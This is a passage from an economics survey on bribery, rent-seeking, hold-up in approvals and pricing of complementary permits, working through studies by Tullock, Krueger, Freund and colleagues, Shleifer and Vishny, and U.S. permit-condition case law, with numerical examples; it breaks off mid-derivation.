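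A survey of 2,827 firms in 58 countries for the 1997 *Global Competitiveness Report* gave a similar result. Firms answered on seven-point scales. Within the same country, firms that scored one point higher on bribery scored an average of 0.27 points higher on time spent with officials. The difference fell to 0.17 points after Kaufmann and Wei adjusted for regulation, industry, firm size and foreign ownership. The link was stronger in Asia, at 0.35 points before those adjustments, although some writers had suggested that bribery worked better there. In the 1996 edition of the survey, firms that reported more bribery also reported a higher cost of capital, the opposite of what one would expect if bribes bought access to cheap loans.

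Managers who complain about everything could produce such a link even if bribes and lost time were unrelated. So Kaufmann and Wei measured how much more harshly each manager rated shared services, such as infrastructure, than other managers in the same country did. Adjusting for this tendency lowered the figure from 0.17 to no less than 0.15.

The surveys had two more serious weaknesses. They asked how common bribes were, so Kaufmann and Wei had to assume that firms reporting more bribery also paid more themselves. They also measured time spent with officials rather than time spent waiting for a decision, and a firm might spend more hours negotiating in order to get its permit sooner.

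### Firm surveys on waiting times

Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers (2016) looked at waiting times directly in *Deals and Delays*, using World Bank surveys from 107 countries. Firms reported how many days particular approvals took and whether officials had expected or requested an informal payment. About 19 percent of the firms applying for a construction permit said officials had.

Freund and colleagues found that firms asked for a bribe waited longer on average than similar firms that were not, the opposite of what we would expect if bribes sped up approvals. They compared firms in the same country, industry and year, and allowed for size, productivity and other characteristics. A construction permit took about 1.5 times as long when officials wanted a bribe, a difference of about 33 days. The ratio was also about 1.5 for operating licenses and electrical connections. For customs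 clearance, where the data covered only some countries in the Middle East and North Africa, it was about 1.2 for exports and 1.4 for imports.

Freund and colleagues also compared applications by the same firm, which removes the effect of any lasting trait that makes a firm both slow to get approvals and a target for bribes. Applications for which officials wanted a bribe took up to 1.8 times as long as the others.

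The grease hypothesis also predicts that the firms most willing to pay should get the fastest approvals. Freund and colleagues found no sign of this. When officials asked for a bribe, more productive firms did no better, and neither did firms that thought businesses like theirs paid larger bribes. Larger firms waited longer. Bribe requests were associated with longer waits even among the firms that got their permits fastest, so there was no favored group that bribes helped.

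If bribes speed up approvals, they should also help most where the official procedure is slowest. Freund and colleagues compared countries where a construction permit officially took more than 200 days with the rest. Their estimates imply that in the slow countries, firms asked for a bribe waited about 1.4 times as long as other firms, compared with about 1.7 times as long elsewhere. The difference fits the hypothesis but could be due to chance, and even in the slow countries, bribe requests went with longer waits.

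Méon and Weill (2010) offer some support for the claim. They found that corruption does less harm to a country's economic efficiency where institutions are ineffective, and may even be associated with higher efficiency. However, they compared whole economies and did not measure how long approvals take.

There is also evidence that firms escape some official burdens. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett found that the official time for a procedure did not predict how long firms took to complete it, and that the gap between the two grew with the formal burden. They read this as a sign that heavier rules leave more room for deals. Hallward-Driemeier says that firms in Africa may avoid the official cost of complying but still pay to avoid it. This fits Huntington's view of bribery as a kind of deregulation, though it doesn't show that firms would be worse off if officials were honest and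 the rules lighter.

### What the surveys cannot separate

Freund and colleagues do not claim that the bribe requests caused the delays. A long wait gives officials more time to ask for money, and complicated projects may lead to both delays and bribes. Comparing applications by the same firm helps with the second problem only if the firm's projects are about equally complicated.

Officials may also target firms in a hurry. Exporters, which may have delivery dates to meet, were about 6 percentage points more likely than similar firms to face a request for payment over a construction permit. Comparing applications by the same firm doesn't solve this problem either, because a firm may need a building permit urgently but have little need for a telephone line. An official who holds back only the urgent application has created the delay, as Myrdal suspected. The firm may still get its permit sooner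 by paying than by refusing. The surveys can't show whether it does, because the main question was whether officials wanted a payment, not whether the firm made one.

Deliberate delay is also puzzling, because a firm that expects an official to hold up its application could offer the bribe on the first day and avoid the wait. Freund and colleagues cite a model by Cadot (1987) in which firms do this, provided each side knows enough about the other. When they don't, delay can convey information, as it does in other kinds of bargaining. An official can learn how much a firm will pay by making it wait, and a firm can hold out to show that it won't pay much.

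Kaufmann and Wei accept that paying bribes can make sense for a single firm in a corrupt system. They argue that firms as a group would still gain from laws that make a refusal to pay credible, such as the 1977 American ban on bribing foreign officials. In their model, an official who knows that a firm cannot pay has less reason to harass it.

To test whether bribes affect approval times, Freund and colleagues would ideally want an experiment in which firms that differed only in their willingness to bribe applied, in the same place and time, to officials who differed only in their willingness to take bribes.

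## The cost of competing for scarce licenses, from 1967

In Lui's queue, a bribe only moves money from an applicant to an official, so the bribe itself causes society no loss. Economists in the 1950s likewise counted a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers to the owner. In 1967 Gordon Tullock objected that people spend time and money trying to win transfers, and that society loses whatever they use up in the attempt.

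### Monopoly profits and theft

Suppose a license makes one firm the only seller of a product. The firm raises the price from 10 to 12, and sales fall from 100 units to 80. Buyers pay the firm 160 more for the 80 units they still buy. They also lose about 20 from giving up the other 20 units, and nobody gains that amount. The standard method counted only this second loss as a social cost.

Measured this way, monopolies and tariffs seemed to do little harm. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, reproduces a table of such estimates that the economist Harvey Leibenstein collected in 1966. The two estimates for monopoly in the United States were 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product, and none of the estimates for tariffs exceeded 1 percent. Leibenstein suggested that the real damage came from protected firms letting their costs rise. Tullock thought the owners of such firms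 would still want the money, so he looked at what they had spent to get the protection. If a firm spends $99 to drive out its rivals and then earns a monopoly profit of $100, its accounts will show a gain of only $1 because the other $99 went into getting the monopoly.

Tullock's 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, drew a comparison with burglary. Burglars put time and tools into stealing and householders buy locks, but none of this produces anything people want for its own sake. The standard method would still find no social cost, because the burglar gains what the victim loses. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) applied the same reasoning to charity, government redistribution and war, where people spend resources to obtain a transfer or to avoid making one.

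Three journals rejected Tullock's 1967 article, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one that its ideas were already well known. It came out in a new journal with few readers. In 1974 Krueger published what Tullock considered essentially the same theory, and he assumed she had not seen his. She called the activity rent-seeking and worked out what it would look like under import licensing.

### Idle plant, small importers and influence

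India allotted import licenses for materials according to capacity, so a firm could get more licenses by building more plant. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 a year to own and brings in licenses worth 1,200 a year. The firm gains by buying the machine even if it never runs. But if every firm expands by 10 percent and the total quantity of licenses doesn't change, each firm's share stays the same, and the only result is more idle machines. Krueger expected to find the most idle capacity in industries with the highest rents.

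For consumer goods, governments often divided the licenses among wholesalers in proportion to what each applied for, and almost anyone could become a wholesaler. Suppose a quota allows 10,000 units, each unit brings a margin of 10, and a wholesaler spends 2,000 a year on an office and warehouse that can handle 1,000 units. Ten firms could handle the whole quota, but each would take in 10,000, five times its costs, so others would join. Entry stops at fifty firms, when each gets 200 units and just covers its costs. Together the fifty firms spend 100,000 on work that ten could do for 20,000. None of them makes an unusual profit, so an investigator would see no sign of a rent in their accounts.

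Where officials themselves choose who gets a license, firms also spend money to influence the choice. They send people to the capital or move their offices there. Some pay bribes, hire officials' relatives, or give officials jobs when they retire. Krueger observed that few businesses specialize in influencing officials or think of themselves as rent-seekers. Ordinary firms do it as part of their business, so its cost is hard to separate from their other costs.

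### Why a quota can cost more than a tariff

Krueger's main result is that an import quota costs more than a tariff that lets in the same quantity when people compete for the import licenses. Her model has farmers, who grow food for home use and export, and traders, who exchange some of the food for imports. A numerical version of the model shows where the extra cost comes from.

Suppose a farm worker produces food worth 10 a year and a trader can handle 10 units of imports a year. Under free trade, traders have to earn as much as farm workers, so they charge a margin of 1 on each unit. The government then uses licenses to limit imports to 1,000 units, which 100 traders can handle, and scarcity raises the margin to 3. Those traders would earn 30 each, so people leave farming to compete for the licenses until the average income of everyone trading or trying to trade falls to 10. The total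 margin of 3,000 supports 300 people at that income, 200 more than the work requires. The country still imports only 1,000 units, and it loses the food worth 2,000 that those 200 people would have grown.

A tariff of 2 per unit would hold imports to roughly the same level at roughly the same price. The treasury would collect 2,000, traders would earn 10, and the other 200 people would stay on the farms. The quota therefore costs 2,000 more than the tariff, which equals the rents of 2 on each of 1,000 units. The two amounts are equal because every farm worker is assumed to produce 10. If land is scarce and each extra worker adds less, the rents exceed the value of the lost food.

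A tariff normally does less damage if buyers hardly cut back when the price rises, but a quota does more. Such buyers push up the price of the limited supply, which increases the rents and the resources that people spend competing for them. Krueger also found that giving every license to one importer would generally leave the country with a higher real income than letting many compete, though perhaps with a worse distribution of it. A government can therefore avoid the waste by ending the competition, but only by openly favoring someone.

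Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, gives American labor unions as an example of a closed contest. Unions had often restricted membership to people who were white or were the sons of members. Outsiders could not buy either qualification, so they had little reason to spend money trying to get in. Posner also saw a case for auctioning television licenses instead of holding hearings, because the winner's bid is a transfer to the public, while the money all the applicants spend on lawyers and hearings is a real cost.

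### Competition for the posts that collect bribes

Krueger came to think that corruption matters once everybody knows where the money is and competes for it, though perhaps not in one or two isolated cases. As a graduate student, she had been taught that it did not much matter, she recalled in a 2024 interview quoted in Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*. The official receives what the applicant pays, so a bribe could seem to avoid the waste of competing for licenses.

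Part of that competition is for government jobs. People choosing a career consider the total income they can expect, including bribes. If a post requires a degree, more people will study for one, and some will stay unemployed while they try for an appointment. Suppose a customs post is worth 20,000 more over a career than the next best job, all of it from bribes. Five equally good candidates each give up 4,000 in study and unpaid waiting for a one-in-five chance of getting the post. Together they give up 20,000, as much as the bribes are worth to the one who gets it.

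Candidates can also bribe whoever makes the appointments. That payment is a transfer too, but it makes the appointing official's job more valuable, so people compete for that job instead. Posner makes the same argument about officials who can sell monopolies. Krueger's argument requires only that the hope of gain leads others to spend time and money trying to become officials. She did not claim that all officials take bribes, or that they would resign if the bribes stopped.

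The argument requires the post to pay more than other work. Henderson and Kuncoro's account of Indonesia suggests that some towns cut salaries by as much as they expect officials to take in bribes. Candidates there would have nothing extra to compete for.

### Estimates for India, Turkey and the United States

Krueger's figure of 7.3 percent of national income for rents in India in 1964 is the sum of rough values for five sources.

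| Source of rents | Rs million | How Krueger valued them |
|---|---|---|
| Import licenses | 10,271 | 75 percent of the value of imports |
| Controlled goods, such as steel, cement and cars, and foreign exchange used illegally | 3,000 | The low end of another author's range |
| Railways | 602 | Reported commissions of 20 percent on purchases, plus unofficial loading fees |
| Bank credit | 407 | A bank rate of 6 percent, when she thought it would take at least 8 percent to balance supply and demand |
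| Public investment | 365 | A loss of 5 percent of spending |
| Total | 14,645 | |

India's national income that year was Rs 201 billion. Krueger left out many smaller controls, as well as investment licensing, which she had no valid basis for valuing, so her total is too low. But import licenses account for 70 percent of it, so the result depends mostly on how she valued them. If they were worth 50 percent of the value of imports instead of 75, the total would be about 5.6 percent of national income. At 100 percent, the lowest value the Santhanam Committee gave, it would be about 9 percent.

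Krueger had better data for Turkey, where a colleague had collected prices for a sample covering about a tenth of imports in 1968. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She allowed wholesalers a 50 percent markup, which left 1,404 million as the value of the licenses, about 2.6 times the goods' cost on arrival. Since imports were 6 percent of national income, licenses for all imports would have been worth about 15 percent of gross national product (GNP). This assumes that the sample was typical and that a 50 percent markup covered the wholesalers' real costs. With a 100 percent markup, the same data would give about 7.5 percent.

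Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, put the cost of rent-seeking in India at 30 to 45 percent of GNP in 1980–81, far above Krueger's 7.3 percent. They counted more kinds of control than Krueger did, covering foreign trade and the markets for capital, goods and labor, so the difference cannot show how much rent-seeking had grown. They also assumed that the resources used up in seeking rents were worth as much as the rents themselves. It is hard to believe that Indians used up resources worth 30 to 45 percent of the country's output in pursuit of privileges.

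Posner made a similar estimate for the United States. He collected estimates of how far regulation had raised prices in six industries, including airlines, trucking and milk, and assumed that half of the regulated sector's output came from markets like these. The social cost came to about 1.7 percent of GNP, compared with 0.6 percent for monopoly in manufacturing and mining. He conceded that not all of the airlines' share was waste. Regulation stopped airlines from competing on price, so they spent the extra revenue on better service, which was worth something to passengers, though less than it cost.

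All these calculations measure rents and then assume that people spend about that much to get them. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, describe this as spending $1 to capture $1. Krueger acknowledged that it was difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe how competitive rent-seeking was. Her figures measure a loss only if people compete for the rents.

### How much contestants spend

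In 1980 Tullock proposed a model of how much people would spend, in an essay later reprinted in Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004). In its simplest form, n equal contestants compete for a prize worth R, such as a license. Each chooses how much to spend and gets nothing back if he loses. His chance of winning is his share of the total spending, as if he were buying tickets in a raffle. If contestant i spends xᵢ and everyone together spends X, his expected gain is

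R(xᵢ/X) − xᵢ.

Spending one more unit raises his chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X². He stops when that extra chance is worth exactly what it costs, so

R(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1.

Since the contestants are equal, each spends X/n. Substituting this for xᵢ gives

X = (n − 1)R/n.

For a prize of 1,000, two contestants spend 250 each, or half the prize in total. Ten contestants spend only 90 each, but together they spend 900, or 90 percent of the prize.

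Posner imagined ten firms competing for a monopoly worth $1 million and concluded that each would spend $100,000, using up the whole prize. In Tullock's model each would spend $90,000 and could expect to come out $10,000 ahead, which would attract more firms. But if each firm must also spend $10,000 on an application before it can compete, the expected gain disappears, entry stops at ten, and total spending is again $1 million. The whole prize is therefore wasted only if outsiders can join for as long as it pays.

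It also depends on the contestants being evenly matched. Suppose a license is worth 1,000 to an established importer but only 250 to a newcomer, who would have to pay others to distribute the goods. By the same calculation, the importer spends 160 and the newcomer 40, and the importer wins four times out of five. Together they spend 200, whereas two importers who each valued the license at 1,000 would spend 500.

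Spending also depends on the approver's discretion. The model can allow for this by raising each contestant's spending to a power r before calculating the shares. For moderate values of r, equal contestants then spend r(n − 1)R/n in total. If r is 1/2, two contestants spend a quarter of the prize instead of half. If r is zero, as it would be if the approver drew lots that nobody could rig, they spend nothing.

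Tullock also thought that contestants might together spend more than the prize was worth when a small advantage in spending nearly guarantees victory. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* shows instead that rational contestants never do so on average, though they can in a particular contest. When the bigger of two spenders always wins, their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize half the time.

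### Why the spending often looks too small

Economists looking for this spending often find far less than the prize seems to justify, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. In the Indonesian garlic case, for example, the alleged bribe was about a twentieth of the importers' margin.

The winner can spend little even when the contestants together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. In Tullock's model, each of twenty equal contestants would spend just under 5 percent of the prize's value, for a total of 95 percent. Posner argued that most of the cost of obtaining monopolies had escaped notice because unsuccessful contestants bore it, in failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications for bank charters.

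The garlic case doesn't fit the model well, however, because most of the alleged bribe was due per kilogram imported, so an importer who got no quota would not have owed that part. When only the winner pays, competition raises the bribe but the losers spend nothing on bribes, and any waste comes from people competing for the official's position.

Benefits that a whole industry shares also attract less spending. According to Econlib, Krueger wrote about licenses, which go to individual firms, while Tullock wrote about tariffs, which help every domestic producer. Suppose a tariff is worth 1,000 to an industry of ten equal firms. A firm that lobbies for it pays the full cost of its campaign but gets only 100 of the benefit, so each firm has reason to leave the lobbying to the others. This may explain why firms spend little on lobbying for tariffs, but not why a firm would spend little on seeking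 a license for itself.

Secrecy reduces the number of contestants. An official who sells licenses illegally cannot advertise them, and is safer dealing with a few people he trusts. In Tullock's model, ten contestants together spend 90 percent of the prize's value, but two spend only 50 percent, and a single insider has no rival to outspend. Krueger answered a similar objection by arguing that competition requires only enough people at the margin who are willing to break the law. She added that in many countries most lines of business were closed to anyone who refused to seek rents. Her reply is persuasive for a system as large as India's import licensing, which thousands of firms knew about, but less so for a single permit that an official sells in private.

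How much people spend on rent-seeking also affects whether political redistribution is efficient. Hillman contrasts Tullock with Gary Becker, who concluded that it is. Becker counted the losses from distorted prices but left out spending on rent-seeking. If that spending is usually small, the omission does little harm to his conclusion.

### Spending, cost and what the winner does

Khan (2000), in *Rent-Seeking as Process*, argues that the early models identified what people spend on seeking rents, not the cost to society. Suppose ten contestants spend a total of 900 competing for a prize of 1,000, and 700 of that goes to bribes. Only the other 200 directly uses up labor or materials. The bribes add to the social cost only to the extent that people use resources to compete for the posts that collect them or to hide the payments. Khan also notes that later models, starting with Congleton in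 1980 and Rogerson in 1982, found much lower costs under different institutions.

Outsiders can rarely observe the spending directly. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent seeking*, describe the contest as persuasion, or a quest for influence over whoever decides who will benefit, and much of that leaves no public record. Recent theorists therefore try to explain what share of a rent the contestants use up, instead of assuming they use up all of it. Dickson et al. note that this can help estimate the losses to society and work out how the holder of a rent could get the most effort from the contestants. The share greatly affects the national estimates. If contestants used up half of the rents Krueger counted in India, the loss was about 3.6 percent of national income.

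In 1982 Jagdish Bhagwati, who had studied India's import controls, proposed a broader category, "directly unproductive profit-seeking activities", for ways of making money that use up resources without producing goods or services. According to Econlib, Krueger came across an extreme case in Turkey, where exporters shipped stones, collected the export subsidy and dumped the stones overboard.

But Khan explains that Bhagwati also showed such activity can leave society better off if it destroys a harmful rent. Suppose importers spend 500 on lobbying against a quota that costs the country 2,000 a year. The lobbying itself produces nothing, but if it succeeds, the country recovers the 500 in three months.

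Khan argues that the rents themselves matter more than the cost of seeking them. He compared South Korea, Malaysia, Thailand and the Indian subcontinent and concluded that rent-seeking costs differed relatively little among them. The successful East Asian economies had substantial corruption throughout their years of fast growth. He argues that they did better because more of their rents raised output, such as subsidies that helped firms master new technology.

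## Approvals that come after the money is spent, from the 1970s

Krueger's importers spent money to win licenses. An applicant may also have to spend heavily on the project itself before the approver decides, and it is hard to turn a half-built factory back into cash. An approver who waits until the money is spent can ask for more. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands a larger share after the other has spent money it cannot recover. The main loss comes from projects that investors never start because they expect this demand.

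### The same approval, before and after

Suppose a project costs 100, which the investor cannot recover, and is worth 150 if an official later approves it and nothing if he refuses. Once the investor has spent the 100, the approval is worth the full 150 to him. An official who bargains for half takes 75 and leaves the investor 75, which is 25 less than he spent. An investor who foresees this will not invest, and the project's net gain of 50 is lost.

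If they bargain before the spending, they have only the surplus of 50 to divide. An even split gives each of them 25, and the project goes ahead. The official therefore does worse when he is in the stronger position, because the project does not go ahead and he gets nothing.

The official would gain by promising in advance to take only 25. But once the investor has spent the money, the official could get more by breaking the promise, so the investor has little reason to believe it. Paying the 25 early doesn't help either, unless the official issues a final approval in return and can't make a second demand.

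Late approval also widens the range of possible bribes. Suppose the official's expected penalty is 60. Before the spending, the approval is worth only 50 to the investor, so no bribe can benefit them both. After the spending, it is worth 150, so any bribe between 60 and 150 can benefit both. Demands should therefore rise as a project nears completion, as they did for truck drivers at the later checkpoints on their routes in Aceh, Indonesia.

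The danger depends on how much the investor could recover without the approval. If he could sell the unapproved project for 60, he and the official would have only 90 to divide. The official would take 45 and the investor would end up with 105, so the project would go ahead.

### From mines to wage bargains

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described the problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine has to offer good terms, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or demand part of the ownership. Vernon called the original deal an "obsolescing bargain".

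Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, analyzed the same danger between private firms. They called the amount at risk an appropriable quasi-rent, which is what an asset earns in its present use beyond what it could earn in its next best use. In the example with a resale value of 60, the quasi-rent is 90. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, later described this as the "hold-up" potential that firm-specific investments create. A manufacturer can protect itself by buying the supplier it depends on, a remedy that is not legally open to a developer who depends on a planning office.

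In 1985 the economist Oliver Williamson described a "fundamental transformation" in which many possible partners compete before a deal, but afterward neither side can easily switch to another. Similarly, a developer can choose among many towns until he buys land in one.

In 1984 Paul Grout showed that the problem also affects how much people invest. In his model, a firm buys equipment and then bargains over wages with a union that cannot commit to terms in advance. The firm invests less than would be best for the firm and the union together.

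The same reasoning applies to an approver. Suppose spending k produces a project worth 20√k if the official approves it. The total gain, 20√k − k, is largest when k is 100, which gives a project worth 200 and a gain of 100. If the investor expects the official to take half the project's value, the investor maximizes 10√k − k and spends only 25. The project is then worth 100, the official takes 50, the investor gains 25, and the total gain is 75 instead of 100.

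In this example, an investor who expects to keep a share s of the value spends 100s², so he builds at the best scale only if he keeps all the value. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) cites a similar result from earlier work, that investment is inefficient unless the investor holds all the bargaining power. If the project's size is fixed, as in the first example, the investor goes ahead as long as he keeps two-thirds of the 150.

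A lawful favor that costs the investor 75 keeps him out just as a bribe of that size would. The official might ask for a new road that would benefit the public, but the town won't get one from investors who have gone elsewhere.

### Renegotiated concessions in Latin America

A concession is a contract under which a private firm builds or improves a road, water system or power network and recovers its money from users over many years. Once the firm has invested, it is in much the same position as Vernon's mining company. It cannot take what it has built elsewhere, and the government can press for new terms.

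The parties often renegotiate these contracts. In Latin America and the Caribbean, they renegotiated 68 percent of contracts overall, with rates of 92 percent in water, 78 percent in transport and 41 percent in electricity. They did so fairly soon, about 3.1 years after signature. The figures come from International Transport Forum slides that cite Guasch (2004), *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, apparently with an update in 2012.

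These figures don't show how often governments held up investors, because a firm can also hold up a government. The firm may bid low to win the contract and then ask for higher charges, knowing that the government would struggle to find another operator. New terms can also help both sides, for instance when a city grows faster than expected. *Infrastructure concessions in Latin America*, by Guasch, Laffont and Straub, presents a model of renegotiations started by governments and tests it on 307 water and transport projects in five countries. The model allows for some renegotiations that benefit both sides and others that only shift rents.

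Weak enforcement is one likely cause. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) models renegotiation as the result of imperfectly enforced contracts and tests the model on nearly 1,000 concessions. But the ITF slides also give a rate of 40 percent for American highways, so the problem isn't confined to countries with weak courts. The slides suggest that additions to projects in Chile point to poor preparation.

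### Conditions on American building permits

The U.S. Supreme Court has tried to separate fair conditions on a building permit from hold-up. In *Nollan* (1987), the California Coastal Commission would let a couple replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Court ruled against the commission, requiring a condition to have an "essential nexus" to the government's interest in regulating the land. In *Dolan* (1994), it added that a condition must have "rough proportionality" to the effects of the project. It restated both requirements in *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024).

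Suppose a new house will add traffic that costs the county 8,000 to handle. A road fee of 8,000 meets both requirements. A fee of 8,000 to fund a swimming pool fails the first, and a road fee of 23,000 fails the second. The Court gave the example of a planning commission that refuses a permit unless the owner hosts its holiday party or pays for one at a pub. The owner will probably give in if the permit is worth more than the party. The Court called such demands extortion, even though no official takes any money. It also called conditions that match a project's harm "a hallmark of responsible land-use policy".

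George Sheetz had to pay El Dorado County, California, a $23,420 traffic fee before he could put a small prefabricated house on his land. The county took the fee from a schedule based on the type and location of the building, without calculating how much traffic his house would cause. California's courts held that the constitutional test for permit conditions covered only demands that officials make case by case. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but did not decide how closely a fee for a whole class of properties must match the effects of each development.

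Sheetz still lost in July 2025, when the California Court of Appeal upheld the fee. According to the law firm BBK (2025), the court held that credible data and a reasonable method were enough, without a separate finding for each parcel. *Sheetz after Sheetz* (Hodges 2026), written by Sheetz's lawyer, reports that California's highest court then removed the appeal ruling's force as precedent and that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. It also reports that the county, in a separate lawsuit over missing paperwork, agreed to refund about $9.5 million in traffic fees from 2015 and 2016, a period that includes Sheetz's payment.

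A published schedule poses less of a hold-up risk than a case-by-case demand, even when the fee is too high. A buyer who knows that a permit will cost $23,420 can offer that much less for the land or look in another county, but he can't plan for a demand that an official makes up after the purchase. *Sheetz* protects owners from excessive fees, but a binding schedule already removes much of the surprise.

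### What builders pay to skip the wait

Permits can be costly for builders even when nobody makes an improper demand. Large apartment projects that needed discretionary approval spent a median of 7.5 months in permitting in Boston, 13 in Los Angeles and 33 in San Francisco, according to White House Council of Economic Advisers figures quoted by the Dreier Roundtable.

In *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, Soltas and Gruber (2026) estimated how much approval adds to the price of land in Los Angeles County, where some landowners get a project approved and then sell the land together with the permits. Using listings from 1995 to 2024, they tracked the prices of vacant lots that were listed both with and without permits, and compared them with lots that never got permits. Approval raised the price by 50 percent, or about $48 per square foot.

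In their model, raw land has a chance q of getting its permit each year. If r is the yearly interest rate and c is the yearly cost of pursuing the permit, as a share of the land's value, the premium for approved land is

(r + c)/q.

If r and c are both 10 percent and q is 40 percent, the average wait is two and a half years and the premium is 50 percent, half for waiting and half for effort. Soltas and Gruber's estimates also suggest a roughly even split, but they are too imprecise to rule out that waiting accounts for the whole premium.

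A lot that sells for $1 million without permits would thus sell for $1.5 million with them. In a competitive land market, the $1.5 million equals the gap between what the finished homes will sell for and what they cost to build. Permitting accounts for $500,000 of that gap, or a third.

Buyers of approved land were also 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to finish building within four years, compared with about 35 percent without preapproval. This result is less certain than the price premium because Soltas and Gruber had to compare different lots, and faster builders may prefer approved land.

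The premium doesn't measure bribes or excessive demands. Permit fees paid before approval came to only about 1.2 percent of the raw land's value. Buyers may be paying part of the premium for information, since an approved lot is less likely to have hidden problems. Soltas and Gruber found higher premiums where the risk of lead pollution was greater, and calculated that reduced uncertainty could explain up to 40 percent of the premium.

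### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to get the approval before committing the money. According to Soltas and Gruber, the two largest American homebuilders control about 80 percent of their land through options, which they intend to exercise only after they have the approvals. If the town refuses, they don't have to buy the land. In Los Angeles, however, preapproval shifted the wait from developers to landowners almost one for one, so the total was no shorter. Most of the sellers seem to have been investors who specialize in getting permits. The applicant must also pay for plans, and architecture and engineering alone cost about 12.6 percent of the raw land's value.

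An early promise can also protect an investor so fully that he has little reason to meet the other side's needs. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a paper mainly about AI systems, includes results from an experiment with people in which a seller could adapt a product to a buyer's needs at his own expense. When the contract guaranteed the sale at a fixed price, the seller adapted the product in only 15 of 64 pairs. When the buyer could choose whether to buy at that price, the seller did so in 50 of 55. A permit that stayed valid whatever the builder put up would have the same weakness as the guaranteed sale, so an early approval has to set conditions.

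Vested rights let an owner build an approved project even if officials later change their minds, so the public has to accept a building that newer rules might forbid. In Los Angeles the right passes to whoever buys the land, but it covers one exact project, down to the floor plans and exterior materials. A builder who wants a different layout loses the approval and faces new reviews.

Deadlines address delay only if missing them has a consequence. Under a silence-as-consent rule, an applicant who gets no decision by the deadline can go ahead as if the official had said yes. California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 provides for this for many development permits. The European Union's 2006 Services Directive makes it the default for authorizing service businesses, with exceptions in the public interest. Soltas and Gruber think deadlines suit cases where waiting is the main burden. But deadlines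 have to cover every office involved. AIA Los Angeles (2026), an architects' association, counts twelve city departments that review projects in sequence, so a delay in one holds up the whole project.

If a rule approves applications automatically once a deadline passes, an official short of time can get around it by refusing whatever he hasn't checked, or by calling an application incomplete so that the clock never starts. If he does neither, dangerous projects may go through unexamined. The rule weakens the threat behind an extortive bribe but makes a collusive one safer, because an official can let a bad project through without signing anything, by leaving the file on his desk until the deadline passes and blaming his workload.

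Repeated dealing can make an official's promise believable. Suppose he sees one project like the first example each year and has promised to take only 25 from each. If he breaks his word and takes 75, he gains 50 now, but no investor comes back and he loses 25 a year. Leaving interest aside, cheating pays only if he expects fewer than two more projects. An official about to move to another post may well cheat. Long relationships also make it easier for an official and a few familiar firms to trust each other with collusive bribes, while newcomers lack that history. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* studies bargainers who gain from a reputation for stubbornness rather than fairness, because they seem unwilling to revise their offers.

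### What a late check can learn

The best argument for late approval is that the approver knows more by then. A regulator can't judge a new drug before the company has paid for trials, and an inspector can't test wiring that nobody has installed.

Suppose the project that costs 100 and is worth 150 has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, in which case opening it would do 400 of damage. Nobody can tell whether it is dangerous until it is built. Approving it in advance, with no later check, gives an expected gain of 50 minus expected damage of 80, a loss of 30. If an honest official inspects the finished project and blocks it when it is dangerous, society gains 50 four times out of five and loses the 100 cost the fifth time, an average gain of 20. The investor expects the same 20, so he goes ahead.

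If the official can also demand half the value of a safe project, the investor expects to lose 40 and stays out. In this example, a late check is worth having as long as the official can refuse a project only because it is dangerous. That requires a standard that others can verify, which is hardest to write for the novel projects where late information is most useful.

Late approval also tempts investors to build before asking for permission. Suppose the project costs 100 and produces something worth 150, but everyone knows from the start that it will do 120 of damage to its neighbors. It should not go ahead, because the cost and damage total 220. Once it is built, however, the 100 has been spent, and an official who considers only what can still change will compare 150 with 120 and approve it. The investor gains 50 and the neighbors lose 120. The official could threaten to refuse such projects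 even after completion, but investors may not believe him, because he would have to scrap something worth more than the harm it does.

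## One approver or many: how permits in series are priced, from 1993

A factory or an apartment block usually needs approval from several offices, and one refusal can make the others worthless. Economists call such permits complementary. In *Corruption* (1993), Shleifer and Vishny treated officials who sell permits like firms that sell goods, and worked out how the total price depends on whether the officials set their charges together. They concluded that corruption is especially high under weak governments that do not control their agencies.

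### Adding to the fee or stealing it

Shleifer and Vishny distinguish corruption without theft, where an official passes the legal fee on to the treasury and charges a bribe on top, from corruption with theft, where he keeps the whole payment and hides the sale.

Suppose the number of people who will buy a permit is

Q = 100 − P,

where P is everything they have to pay for it, and the legal fee is 60. An honest official sells 40 permits, and the treasury collects 2,400. An official who adds a bribe b to the fee sells 40 − b permits. His income, b(40 − b), is largest when b is 20, so applicants pay 80 and only 20 of them get a permit. An official who steals the fee has nothing to hand over, so he maximizes P(100 − P) and charges 50. Applicants then pay 10 less than the law requires and 50 of them get permits, but the treasury gets nothing.

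Applicants have good reason to report an official who demands a bribe on top of the fee, but not one who pockets the fee and charges them less. Theft also spreads through competition between applicants. An importer who pays a customs officer half the duty can undersell rivals who pay all of it, and those rivals then need a corrupt officer to compete.

### How the number of sellers changes the price

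Without the legal fee, P consists only of bribes. If one official, or a group acting as one, sells all the approvals a project needs, the income P(100 − P) is largest when P is 50. The seller serves 50 applicants and collects 2,500.

Suppose instead that two officials each control one of two required permits and set their charges separately, at p₁ and p₂. The official who charges p₁ earns

p₁(100 − p₁ − p₂),

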